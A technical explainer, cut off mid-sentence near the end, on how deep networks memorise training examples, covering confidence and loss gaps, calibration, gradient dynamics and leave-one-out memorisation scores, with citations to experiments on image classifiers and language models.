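# Memorisation in deep networks: why models are more confident on their training data, and how it is measured

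## Confidence, loss and the gap between training and test data

A deep neural network is a function with a very large number of weights. Training adjusts those weights until the function gives good answers on a collection of examples. The trained network usually makes fewer mistakes on those examples, and gives the correct answer a higher probability, than it does on new examples of the same kind. A common explanation is memorisation, meaning that the weights store information about individual examples as well as the patterns that many examples share. Most early work on memorisation used image classifiers, but language models raise the same issue because they produce their probabilities in the same way.

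### From scores to probabilities

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier with ten classes takes in the pixels of a picture and puts out ten numbers, one per class. These raw scores, the logits, can be any real numbers and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides by the total, which makes the values add up to 1. For n classes with logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class k is

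pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

A language model does this over a much larger set of classes. Given the text so far, it outputs one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax turns them into 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Each next-token prediction is therefore a classification, so predicting a sentence of twenty tokens takes twenty classifications in a row.

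Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four logits doesn't change the probabilities. Doubling them keeps the words in the same order but raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. A network can therefore become more confident by scaling up its logits, without changing any of its answers, which is one reason its probabilities may not match its accuracy.

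Confidence is the probability that a model gives to the correct label or next token. Many papers, especially those on calibration, use the word for the highest probability that the model gives to any label, right or wrong. Top probability is a clearer name for this. It equals confidence when the model's answer is right and exceeds it when the answer is wrong.

### Loss and log-odds

Training requires a measure of how bad each answer was, usually the cross-entropy loss. This compares two probability distributions by multiplying the true probability of each class by the negative logarithm of the model's probability for it, then adding up the results. Here the true distribution puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest, so the loss is just −ln(p), where p is the model's confidence in the correct class. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In the toy vocabulary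 the loss is about 0.8 nats if the next word is "all" and about 2.5 if it is "that". Over a longer text the losses add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text, and training normally uses the average per token.

Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on a training picture of a ship, and 0.80 on a similar picture it did not train on. It classifies both correctly, so its accuracy is the same on each. The losses are −ln(0.99), about 0.010 nats, and −ln(0.80), about 0.223 nats. Confidence differs by only 0.19, but the loss on the new picture is about 22 times as large.

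Researchers often use a third scale, the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A confidence of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 and log-odds of about 4.6, while 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.4. The log-odds equal the network's score, or logit, for the correct class minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits, so they measure how far the correct class is ahead of the other classes combined.

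| Confidence | Loss (nats) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

All three scales put examples in the same order, since each is a monotonic function of p. They differ in how they affect averages and how far they spread out values of p near 1. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 changes both confidence and loss by only about 0.009, but the odds grow tenfold. In practice, confidences are often crowded near 1. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025), which studies networks that flag security flaws in source code, compares training samples with unseen ones by loss and logits, because confidence was near 1.0 for most samples and barely distinguished the two groups. Loss and logits did not help much either, since the differences were small and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

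### The gap in accuracy and the gap in confidence

The training set is the set of examples used to adjust the model's weights. The test set comes from the same source but is never used in training. If a researcher splits one pool of images at random, neither part is easier than the other except by chance, so a lasting difference in average performance has to come from the training. But if the test images come from a different camera, or the test documents from a later year, the difference may only reflect the new material.

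The generalisation gap is accuracy on the training set minus accuracy on the test set, though some authors define it with average loss instead. The gap can be very large. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) puts typical training accuracy in deep learning at 95–100%, even where test accuracy is only 50–80%.

The size of the gap between training and test accuracy depends a good deal on how the network is trained. In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on 30,000 images from CIFAR, a widely used collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. With no further measures, the network reached 100% accuracy on its training images and 76.55% on test images. They then added data augmentation, which alters the training images at random so that the network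 seldom gets exactly the same pixels twice. With cropping, mirroring, blanked-out patches and a ready-made set of distortions all in use, training accuracy was 94.94% and test accuracy 89.15%. The gap shrank from more than 23 points to less than 6, mostly because test accuracy improved. Good practice does not remove the gap altogether, however. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) used augmentation and other standard precautions on CIFAR-10, the ten-class version, and their model still had a gap of 8 points, with 92% test accuracy.

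The confidence gap is average confidence on training examples minus average confidence on unseen examples from the same distribution. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding*, measured a similar gap, using top probability, on two ResNet-18 networks. They trained one normally on CIFAR-10 and the other on only 5,000 images without augmentation, to make it overfit severely.

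| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.2% | 91.7% | 0.017 |
| Deliberately overfit | 100.0% | 54.9% | 0.216 |

For the overfit network, the gap in confidence, meaning the probability given to the correct label, must be larger than the 0.216 gap in top probability. The network classified every training image correctly, so its confidence on those images equalled its top probability. It misclassified 45% of the test images, and on those the correct label had less than the top probability, so its average confidence on test images was lower than its average top probability.

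The normal network's gap of 0.017 is also small relative to how much top probability varies from image to image. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki found that the gap was only about 0.15 of that spread, against nearly 1.5 for the overfit network. In a well-trained classifier, we can therefore learn very little about any single image from a difference that shows up in the average over a thousand images.

### Calibration

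A model can be overconfident on unseen data whether or not it is even more confident on its training data. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions that each have a top probability of 0.8. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 of them are correct, and the same agreement holds at every other level of probability. Researchers measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by top probability, take the absolute difference between average top probability and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

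Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes. The old network's average top probability was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average top probability was well above its accuracy. They also followed a 110-layer network through training and found a period when test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose. This can happen because a few confident mistakes can add more to the loss than a larger number of newly correct answers removes. An image whose correct label gets a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 nats, as much as several hundred images at 0.99. Deep networks are not always overconfident, however. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found newer families of image classifiers that are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

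In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) compared calibration error on training and test data for several types of network. Calibration error on the training set was close to zero, even early in training, when the networks still made many mistakes. Calibration error on test data differed from it by no more than the generalisation gap. These findings come from experiments on synthetic CIFAR-like images and have not been proved, and Carrell and colleagues say there are exceptions.

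If a model were perfectly calibrated on both sets, its average top probability would equal its accuracy on each, and the gap in top probability would equal the generalisation gap. In the overfit network of Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, accuracy dropped by 45 points between training and test images, but top probability dropped by only about 22. The network was always right on its training images, so if it was well calibrated there, its top probability averaged close to 1. Its average on unseen images would then be about 0.78, which is far too confident for an accuracy of 0.55. A network that put 0.99 on every answer, right or wrong, would have no gap in top probability but would still be badly calibrated.

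### Overfitting and memorisation

A model overfits when it does markedly better, on average, on the training set than on the test set. Memorisation is defined for individual examples. Roughly, a model has memorised an example if it does well on it only because that example was in the training set.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, show that overfitting and memorisation can each occur without the other. They trained a tiny network on artificial data with two classes. To get overfitting without memorisation, they added noise to the test points until some crossed the boundary between the classes. The training points all lay far from the boundary, and leaving out any one of them would have changed nothing. They then produced memorisation without overfitting by crowding the training points of the two classes together near the boundary and keeping the test points easy to separate. The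 generalisation gap was zero, though the network's answers on individual training points depended on having trained on them. Both experiments make the test data noisier or cleaner than the training data, so they show that the two ideas are distinct, but not how often one occurs without the other when both sets come from the same source. Duddu and colleagues expect to find both together in real applications.

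In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues tested a more realistic case. They added a single sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They stopped training when the loss on separate validation text was lowest, which is the standard way to avoid training for too long. The model still completed the number when given the start of the sentence and the first few digits. In their other experiments too, models began memorising rare sequences long before the validation loss stopped falling. *Parsimonious Inference* (2021) points out that anyone who equates memorisation with training for too long will wrongly conclude that stopping at the right moment prevents it.

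Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Memorization in deep learning* and found no widely adopted definition of memorisation. Many papers use "memorise" to mean "learn" or "fit". One definition for language models counts a token as memorised whenever the model's top prediction matches it, which, as Wei and colleagues point out, is the same as measuring accuracy.

### What the confidence gap leaves open

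A model may be more confident on its training data than on test data because it has memorised particular examples. Testing for this helps to establish whether the model reveals private information about people in its training data, whether it holds copies of copyrighted works, and whether it scores well on a benchmark only because the test questions were in its training data.

Training on an example tends to raise a model's confidence on it. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) takes this as an empirical starting point for membership inference, the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training set. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom and colleagues (2017) showed that the success of such attempts is closely tied to the generalisation gap. But the average confidence gap shows little about how the effect is distributed across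 examples. A gap of 0.017 could mean that training raised confidence by 0.017 on every training image, or by 0.85 on one image in fifty and not at all on the others. Most people would call only the second case memorisation.

The confidence on a single example is also not enough to tell whether a network trained on it, because examples differ in difficulty. Carlini and colleagues note that any decent model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Similarly, the ship picture at 0.99 may be the clearer of the two photographs, and the network might have given it 0.99 without training on it.

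## How training raises confidence on the examples it uses

If the network trained on the ship picture, its confidence in "ship" rose through many small changes to its weights. Networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it. At each step, the training program takes one example or a small batch, calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls how far the weights move.

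### A single update

The calculation begins at the logits. If c is the correct class, the loss is

L = −ln(p_c) = −z_c + ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

and its derivative with respect to the logit of class k is

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The derivative is therefore the predicted probability minus the target. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word vocabulary, if the training text continues with "all", the derivatives are −0.56 for "all" (0.44 minus 1) and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for the other three words. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it pushes the logit for "all" up and the other three down. The push weakens as confidence grows: at a confidence of 0.99, the derivative for the correct class is only −0.01. It never disappears, because softmax cannot give any class a probability of exactly 1.

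An update changes the logits only indirectly, by changing the weights. Since the network uses the same weights for every input, training on one example also alters its predictions for others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows this with handwritten digits. An update on a picture of a 4 has almost no effect on the predictions for a 0, which looks quite different, but a clear effect on those for a 9. Part of that effect is harmful, because the update makes the network more likely to classify the 9 as a 4.

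To compare the effects on two examples, let gᵢ be the gradient for example i, meaning the list of derivatives of its loss with respect to every weight. A step of size η on example i changes the weights by −ηgᵢ. If the step is small, the losses on example i and on some other example j change by about

ΔLᵢ ≈ −η gᵢ·gᵢ = −η‖gᵢ‖²

ΔLⱼ ≈ −η gᵢ·gⱼ = −η‖gᵢ‖‖gⱼ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, checked this kind of approximation on a small digit classifier. Across many updates and 100 random test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978.

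The loss on example i always falls, because a squared length cannot be negative. The loss on example j falls if the two gradients point in similar directions and rises if they point in opposing directions. Suppose both gradients have length 5, the step size is 0.01 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1. Then the step lowers the loss on i by 0.25 nats and the loss on j by 0.025.

A training step can occasionally lower the loss on another example more than on the one it used, for instance if the other example's gradient has the same direction and twice the length, but this cannot happen on average. If i and j are random draws from the same distribution, the average of gᵢ·gⱼ is the squared length of the average gradient. The average of ‖gᵢ‖² exceeds this by the variance of the gradients, summed over all the weights. To first order, the loss therefore falls more on the example used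 than on an unseen one, by an average of η times that variance. This gap is zero only if every example has the same gradient. The component that all gradients share lowers the loss on seen and unseen examples alike, and the gap comes from the differences between gradients.

### Repeated passes

Image classifiers usually go through the whole training set many times, and each pass is an epoch. Garima and colleagues add up the first-order effects over every step that used a given example. The result is that example's influence on the loss of any other example, or on its own:

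influence of i on j = Σ η gᵢ·gⱼ

self-influence of i = Σ η‖gᵢ‖²

With batches of b examples, each term in the self-influence is divided by b. Every term is positive, so the terms add up over epochs, whereas the effects on an unrelated example can be positive at one step and negative at another. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and ranked all the images by self-influence, estimated from the network's last layer. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. This makes sense if correctly labelled images do little to help the network predict a wrong label, because the loss on a mislabelled image then has to fall mainly through updates on that image itself.

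Updates on other examples raise a network's confidence on both training and unseen examples, but updates on a training example itself raise confidence on it further. Later updates can undo this extra increase. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) proves that, in a simplified language model, forgetting depends on how many updates follow and how similar the network's internal activations are across examples.

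In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and saved intermediate versions. Language models usually train with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight based on the recent size of that weight's gradients. Because of this rescaling, an example's update does not point exactly along its own gradient, and the cosine between the two can be well below 1. The cosine was about 0.18 through most of later training for passages that the finished one-billion-parameter model could not reproduce. For passages that the model could reproduce word for word, it was about 0.25 if they occurred at most five times in the training data and 0.3 to 0.4 if they occurred more often.

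Updates on other text had little average effect on the rare passages after early training, but they increasingly worked against the frequent ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the frequent passages needed repetition to stay memorised, while the rare ones happened to depend on directions in the weights that training on other text did not disturb. The evidence is limited because each group had only 32 passages and the updates were simulated from saved checkpoints, as Pythia's developers did not publish the optimiser's internal state.

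### After the last training error

A network that classifies every training example correctly still has a positive loss, and gradient descent can keep lowering it, most easily by scaling up the logits. In a classifier with two classes, the margin of a point is the log-odds of its correct class, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. The confidence in that class is 1/(1 + exp(−margin)). In a linear classifier, doubling the weights doubles every margin without changing any answer.

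| Scale of the weights | Training point, margin 1 | Test point, margin 0.5 | Misclassified test point, margin −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Scaling the weights by 4 reduces the training loss from 0.31 to 0.02 nats but raises the average loss on the two test points from 0.72 to 1.13. Average confidence on the test points stays at 0.50, because the rise on one cancels the drop on the other, so the confidence gap grows from 0.23 to 0.48. If the scale kept growing, confidence would approach 1 on every example the model classifies correctly and 0 on every example it misclassifies, and the confidence gap would approach the generalisation gap.

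The scale is a single number and contains no information about any particular training example. Increasing it widens the confidence gap because all the training points are already on the correct side of the boundary and some test points are not. Memorisation may be the reason for that difference, but the gap can then keep growing without further memorisation.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent does scale up the weights in this way. Their main theorem covers linear classifiers whose training data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies all of them correctly. After t steps the weights are

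w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ points in the direction that keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The logarithm arises because the push on a correctly classified point shrinks roughly as exp(−margin). A margin that grows at a rate proportional to exp(−margin) grows like ln t. The training loss meanwhile falls in proportion to 1/t.

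The direction of the weights also keeps improving, though very slowly, so accuracy on new data can still rise. But if ŵ misclassifies even one example in a validation set (held-out data used to monitor training), the validation loss eventually grows at least in proportion to ln t.

Soudry and colleagues observed the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, although their theorem does not cover deep networks whose layers are all trained at once.

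| Epoch | Size of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the network made fewer validation errors.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, looked at which test images cause the rise in test loss. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value after epoch 150. From then on, the average test loss rose only because of the misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The predicted probabilities became more concentrated on a single class in both groups, so the network grew more confident in its wrong answers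 as well as its right ones, as in the table of margins.

Mukhoti and colleagues also trained networks with focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples the network is already confident about. The ordinary network's last-layer weights were at first smaller than those of the focal-loss networks but overtook them between epochs 150 and 250, as its calibration worsened. With focal loss, the test loss on misclassified images rose much less. These results support the explanation that growing weights cause the overconfidence, but focal loss alters the whole course of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight size.

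*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) separates the harm done by scaling from what the network is still learning. It splits the validation loss into calibration error, which a researcher could remove after training by adjusting the probabilities, and refinement error, which would remain. It estimates both using temperature scaling, which multiplies all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data and so can reverse the kind of scaling in the two-class example. In an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the two errors were lowest at different epochs. Training past the epoch with the lowest validation loss made the network more overconfident but better at telling the classes apart, and its loss after temperature scaling was lower. A rising test loss therefore doesn't prove that a network has begun to memorise at the expense of general patterns.

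Stopping training early can prevent the overconfidence. Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) proved in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* that shallow networks can come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities if training stops at a suitable time, even when the labels are noisy. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for a linear model in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, and showed that the model's expected loss on new data grows without limit if training never stops. Their stopping time depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it.

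### Reused and fresh data

Scaling up the logits lowers the training loss only if the network is right about nearly all the examples it trains on. This soon happens when the network goes through a small training set many times. When every batch consists of new examples, the network keeps getting some of them wrong because it has not trained on them before, and overconfidence on those examples greatly increases the loss.

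Carrell and colleagues compared training on repeated images with training on new ones. They trained small vision transformers, a type of image classifier, to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-5m, a collection of five million synthetic images. One network trained on the same 10,000 images 100 times, while the other trained on a million different images once each, so both processed a million images in total, counting repeats.

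Calibration on test images was similar in the two networks until about batch 500. Early in training, the network with reused images had a calibration error below 0.05 on both training and test data, even though it misclassified over 20% of test images. Its calibration errors on training and test data diverged after about batch 1,000. By batch 4,032, calibration error was approaching zero on the training images and was close to the error rate on the test images. Calibration error is close to the error rate when a network gives nearly every answer a top probability close to 1, because its average top probability then exceeds its accuracy by about the share of answers it gets wrong. In the network with fresh images, calibration error stayed low on both training and test data. Carrell and colleagues also trained networks on reused sets of 500 to 10,000 images and found that the final calibration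 error on test data rose along with the test error.

Later experiments in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that training and test calibration diverge. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, calibration error on the training set began low, peaked partway through training, then fell towards zero as the training margins grew. Carrell and colleagues had instead found that it stayed close to zero. Test calibration did not reliably improve as training calibration did. The contrast was greatest with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the size of an update across different directions. Muon produced unusually large training margins, and calibration error was almost zero on the training data but remained high on the test data. Morosini and colleagues point out that cross-entropy pushes up the margins of misclassified training examples, but nothing does the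 same for misclassified test examples.

The gap between test and training loss can grow with training time without a clear increase in the corresponding gap in calibration error. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) reports this result for a two-layer network trained for longer and longer on 200 artificial examples.

### Language models trained in about one pass

Until recently, developers trained most large language models on each document about once, which is close to Carrell and colleagues' fresh-data case. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested base models, which have not been fine-tuned, and found that all of them were well calibrated when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. The paper attributes this to language model developers watching the loss on held-out text and stopping before it rises, whereas developers of image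 classifiers watch accuracy and often keep training. If a model is overconfident on unseen text, shrinking its logits would lower its loss there, so a model at its lowest test loss cannot be overconfident overall. Berta and colleagues note that models often lose their calibration in fine-tuning, which usually repeats a small dataset several times.

Training on a passage once still lowers the model's loss on it relative to unseen text, but the effect is temporary. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text without repeating any. They compared its loss on unseen text with its loss on text from different points in its past training. The advantage on past text was largest for text processed about 0.15 billion tokens earlier, and it had mostly faded for text between 1 and 5 billion tokens back. At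 the end of the run, the model had a noticeably lower loss on only about the last 1% of its training data. The curve was the same for versions of the model saved between 20 and 500 billion tokens, so in this experiment the model did not retain individual passages for longer as it improved.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, found a similar pattern in models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. The finished models had about the same loss on their earliest training batches as on unseen text, and a lower loss on later batches. One reason is weight decay, a part of AdamW that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so the contribution of an old update fades over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The loss was often lowest on batches shortly before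 the end of training, because developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end and the final updates hardly change the weights. The reduction in loss on later batches was smaller in models trained on more tokens per parameter.

*Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) found that GPT-2 XL, an older language model, performed comparably on early and late training data. The test divided the training data into segments and sampled 1% of each, and it could easily have missed a small dip near the end.

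Language models trained repeatedly on the same data overfit in the same way as image classifiers. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models for many epochs on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Training loss kept falling, but validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose. Larger models reached this minimum in fewer epochs. Averaging the logits of several models trained separately on the same text reduced the rise, so some of it must therefore come from errors that differ from one model to the next.

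The interval between repeats also matters. When Zuo and colleagues trained their small model on the same text in the same order every epoch, a short epoch led to rapid overfitting. With an epoch of 4 billion tokens, validation loss fell as fast as it did when the model trained on new text, presumably because the effect of seeing a passage had mostly faded before it was repeated. But a longer epoch also contains more varied text, which may itself help. In a related experiment, they repeated 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics problems. Adding 6% of web text greatly improved the model's results on a mathematics test, although it hardly changed the interval between repeats.

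## Defining memorisation by leaving an example out

Suppose a network gives a picture of a ship a confidence of 0.99 after training on it. The network has memorised the picture only if its confidence would have been much lower without that training. To test this directly, we can remove the picture from the training set, train again from scratch and compare the two confidences. Feldman turned this comparison into a definition in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, which a later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), calls the first formal definition of memorisation.

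### The memorisation score

Training involves chance, for example in the initial weights and the order of the batches, so the same data can produce different networks. If S is the training set, the memorisation score of example i is

mem(i) = Pr(correct on i after training on S) − Pr(correct on i after training on S without i)

where each probability is the share of training runs that give a network with the right answer. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score is above some fixed level, such as 0.5. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the score works for three pictures in a training set of animals and vehicles.

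| Training image | Correct when trained on it | Correct when left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical photo of a cat | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Cat of a rare, hairless breed | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Cat with the label "truck" | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

A prediction is "correct" here if it matches the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. A network can learn to recognise a typical cat from thousands of other cat pictures, but few of those help it recognise a hairless breed. None would lead it to label a cat as a truck, so it can only learn that label from the mislabelled picture itself.

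A score near zero doesn't always mean that the network has learned a general pattern, because it may get the example wrong either way. Rearranging the definition gives

error when trained on i = error when i is left out − mem(i)

If a network cannot predict an example's label from the rest of the data, it can fit that label only by memorising it. The memorisation score can in principle be negative, though Feldman expects this to be uncommon. The score measures only memorisation of the label. To answer "truck", the network needs enough detail to recognise that one picture, but it need not store enough to reconstruct the picture.

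A second version is the average confidence on example i across runs that include it, minus the average confidence across runs that leave it out. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) defines memorisation this way. The two versions can give different scores. Suppose networks classify the ship picture correctly in every run, but their average confidence is 0.99 when they train on it and 0.80 when they don't. The score based on correctness is then 0, and the score based on confidence is 0.19.

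### Why the average score equals the gap

Suppose the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and average the score over all the examples and over many such training sets. The first term of the definition becomes the expected accuracy on training data. For the second term, removing example i leaves n − 1 independent draws, and the removed example is one more draw from the same distribution, which the network has not trained on. The second term therefore becomes the expected accuracy on unseen data of networks trained on n − 1 examples:

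average score = expected training accuracy (n examples) − expected accuracy on an unseen example (n − 1 examples)

Removing one training example typically changes a model's expected accuracy on unseen data by less than 1/n, according to Feldman. The average memorisation score is therefore almost exactly the generalisation gap. (The lemma printed in Feldman's paper has the two error terms swapped.) The ResNet-18 that Rahmani and colleagues trained without augmentation had a gap of more than 23 points, so its average score must be about 0.23.

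The derivation also works for confidence, since it doesn't require an answer to be either right or wrong. The average confidence-based score equals the confidence gap, again with n − 1 examples in the second term.

Under this definition, memorisation accounts for the whole average gap by construction. Experiments can still measure how the effect is spread over the examples, which the average does not show. If training raises confidence by 0.01 on 90% of examples and by 0.70 on the other 10%, the average rise is 0.079, the same as if confidence rose by 0.079 on every example. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the network has memorised a tenth of its training set in the first case and none of it in the second.

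The confidence-based score also includes some effects that few people would call memorisation. For example, the weights grow late in training, which can widen the confidence gap without changing any answers. This raises the average confidence-based score but does not change the score based on correctness, so a high score based on correctness is better evidence that a network depends on a particular example.

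The identity also holds only if the examples are independent, and real data often come in groups. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect tumours in small image tiles of prostate tissue, some on infrared images and others on ordinary colour images of stained tissue. The gap between training and test accuracy was 11.2 points for infrared and 6.2 for stained tissue. Oh and colleagues then removed the 5% of training tiles that were hardest to learn, retrained, and measured how much accuracy on those tiles fell. By this measure the stained-tissue networks memorised 4.9 points more, although their gap was smaller. They conclude that the infrared networks overfit mainly through misleading patterns that many tiles share.

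If the tiles were independent, such a misleading pattern would still show up in the average score, as a small effect on each of many tiles. But Oh and colleagues put all of a patient's tiles in either the training set or the test set. Leaving out one tile keeps the patient's other tiles in training, whereas the test tiles come from patients the network has never trained on. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences between patients, which leaving out single tiles cannot detect.

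### Estimating scores from random subsets

Measuring the score directly takes far too much computation. An accuracy estimated from k training runs has a standard deviation of up to 1/(2√k), so reducing it to 0.1 can take 25 runs for each left-out example. For a dataset of 50,000 images, this comes to 1.25 million runs, and halving the standard deviation would take four times as many.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by leaving out many images at once:

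1. Draw a random 70% of the training images.
2. Train a network on that subset and record which of all the training images it classifies correctly, including the 30% it did not train on.
3. Repeat with a new subset each time. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, and 4,000 for CIFAR-100.
4. For each image, sort the networks into those whose subset contained it and those whose subset did not. For CIFAR-100 there are about 2,800 of the first and 1,200 of the second.
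5. Subtract the accuracy of the second group on that image from the accuracy of the first.

Every network contributes to the estimate for every image, so the number of networks needed for a given precision no longer depends on the size of the dataset. With t networks on subsets of m images out of n, and p the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n, Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error is at most

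1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + exp(−pt/16)/2

For CIFAR-100, where p is 0.3 and t is 4,000, the bound corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.035, and for ImageNet, 0.049. The proof assumes that the networks that leave an image out are trained on one image fewer than the others. According to the *Supplemental Material for “What Neural Networks Memorize and Why”*, this makes essentially no difference in practice, so Feldman and Zhang drew both groups from the same set of networks, which halved the computation. Even so, an ImageNet network took about half an hour per epoch on eight graphics processors and trained for 100 epochs, so one machine with eight processors would need more than eleven years to train all 2,000.

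The estimate differs from the original score because it averages an image's score over random subsets containing 70% of the training set, which have fewer pictures similar to that image. Larger subsets would come closer to the original definition but would leave fewer networks that had not trained on each image. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a rough balance.

About 32% of ImageNet training images had an estimated score of 0.3 or more. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 images (36%) scored above 0.25. Memorisation played a much smaller part in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that vary less and have many more examples per class. Images with scores near 0 were clearly typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled.

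The identity gives a rough check on how uneven the effect is. The CIFAR-100 networks trained on 70% subsets had a test accuracy of 72.3%. If they classified nearly all their own training images correctly, the average score must have been close to 0.28. Almost two thirds of the images scored below 0.25, whereas a uniform effect would have put them all near the average. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) plotted the published CIFAR-100 scores in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* and found two peaks. In these image classifiers, at least, the gap comes disproportionately from a minority of the training images, and the networks would do about as well on many of the others without training on them.

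Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 estimates with 2,000 networks of each of several types. Two separate sets of ResNet-50 runs gave nearly the same scores, so chance had little effect on the estimates. Three other image networks, ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet, gave high scores to largely the same images as ResNet-50. The overlap was smaller between networks that differed more in accuracy, as expected, because the score is itself a difference between two accuracies.

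### The limit set by differential privacy

Some training methods add noise to limit how much any single example can change the result. Differential privacy defines this limit precisely. A training procedure has pure ε-differential privacy if, for any two training sets that differ in one example, no set of possible results is more than exp(ε) times as likely with one training set as with the other. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee.

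A network that is correct on example i is one such set of results. Let p be its probability when the training set includes i, and q its probability when it doesn't. The guarantee gives p ≤ exp(ε) q, so q is at least exp(−ε) p, and

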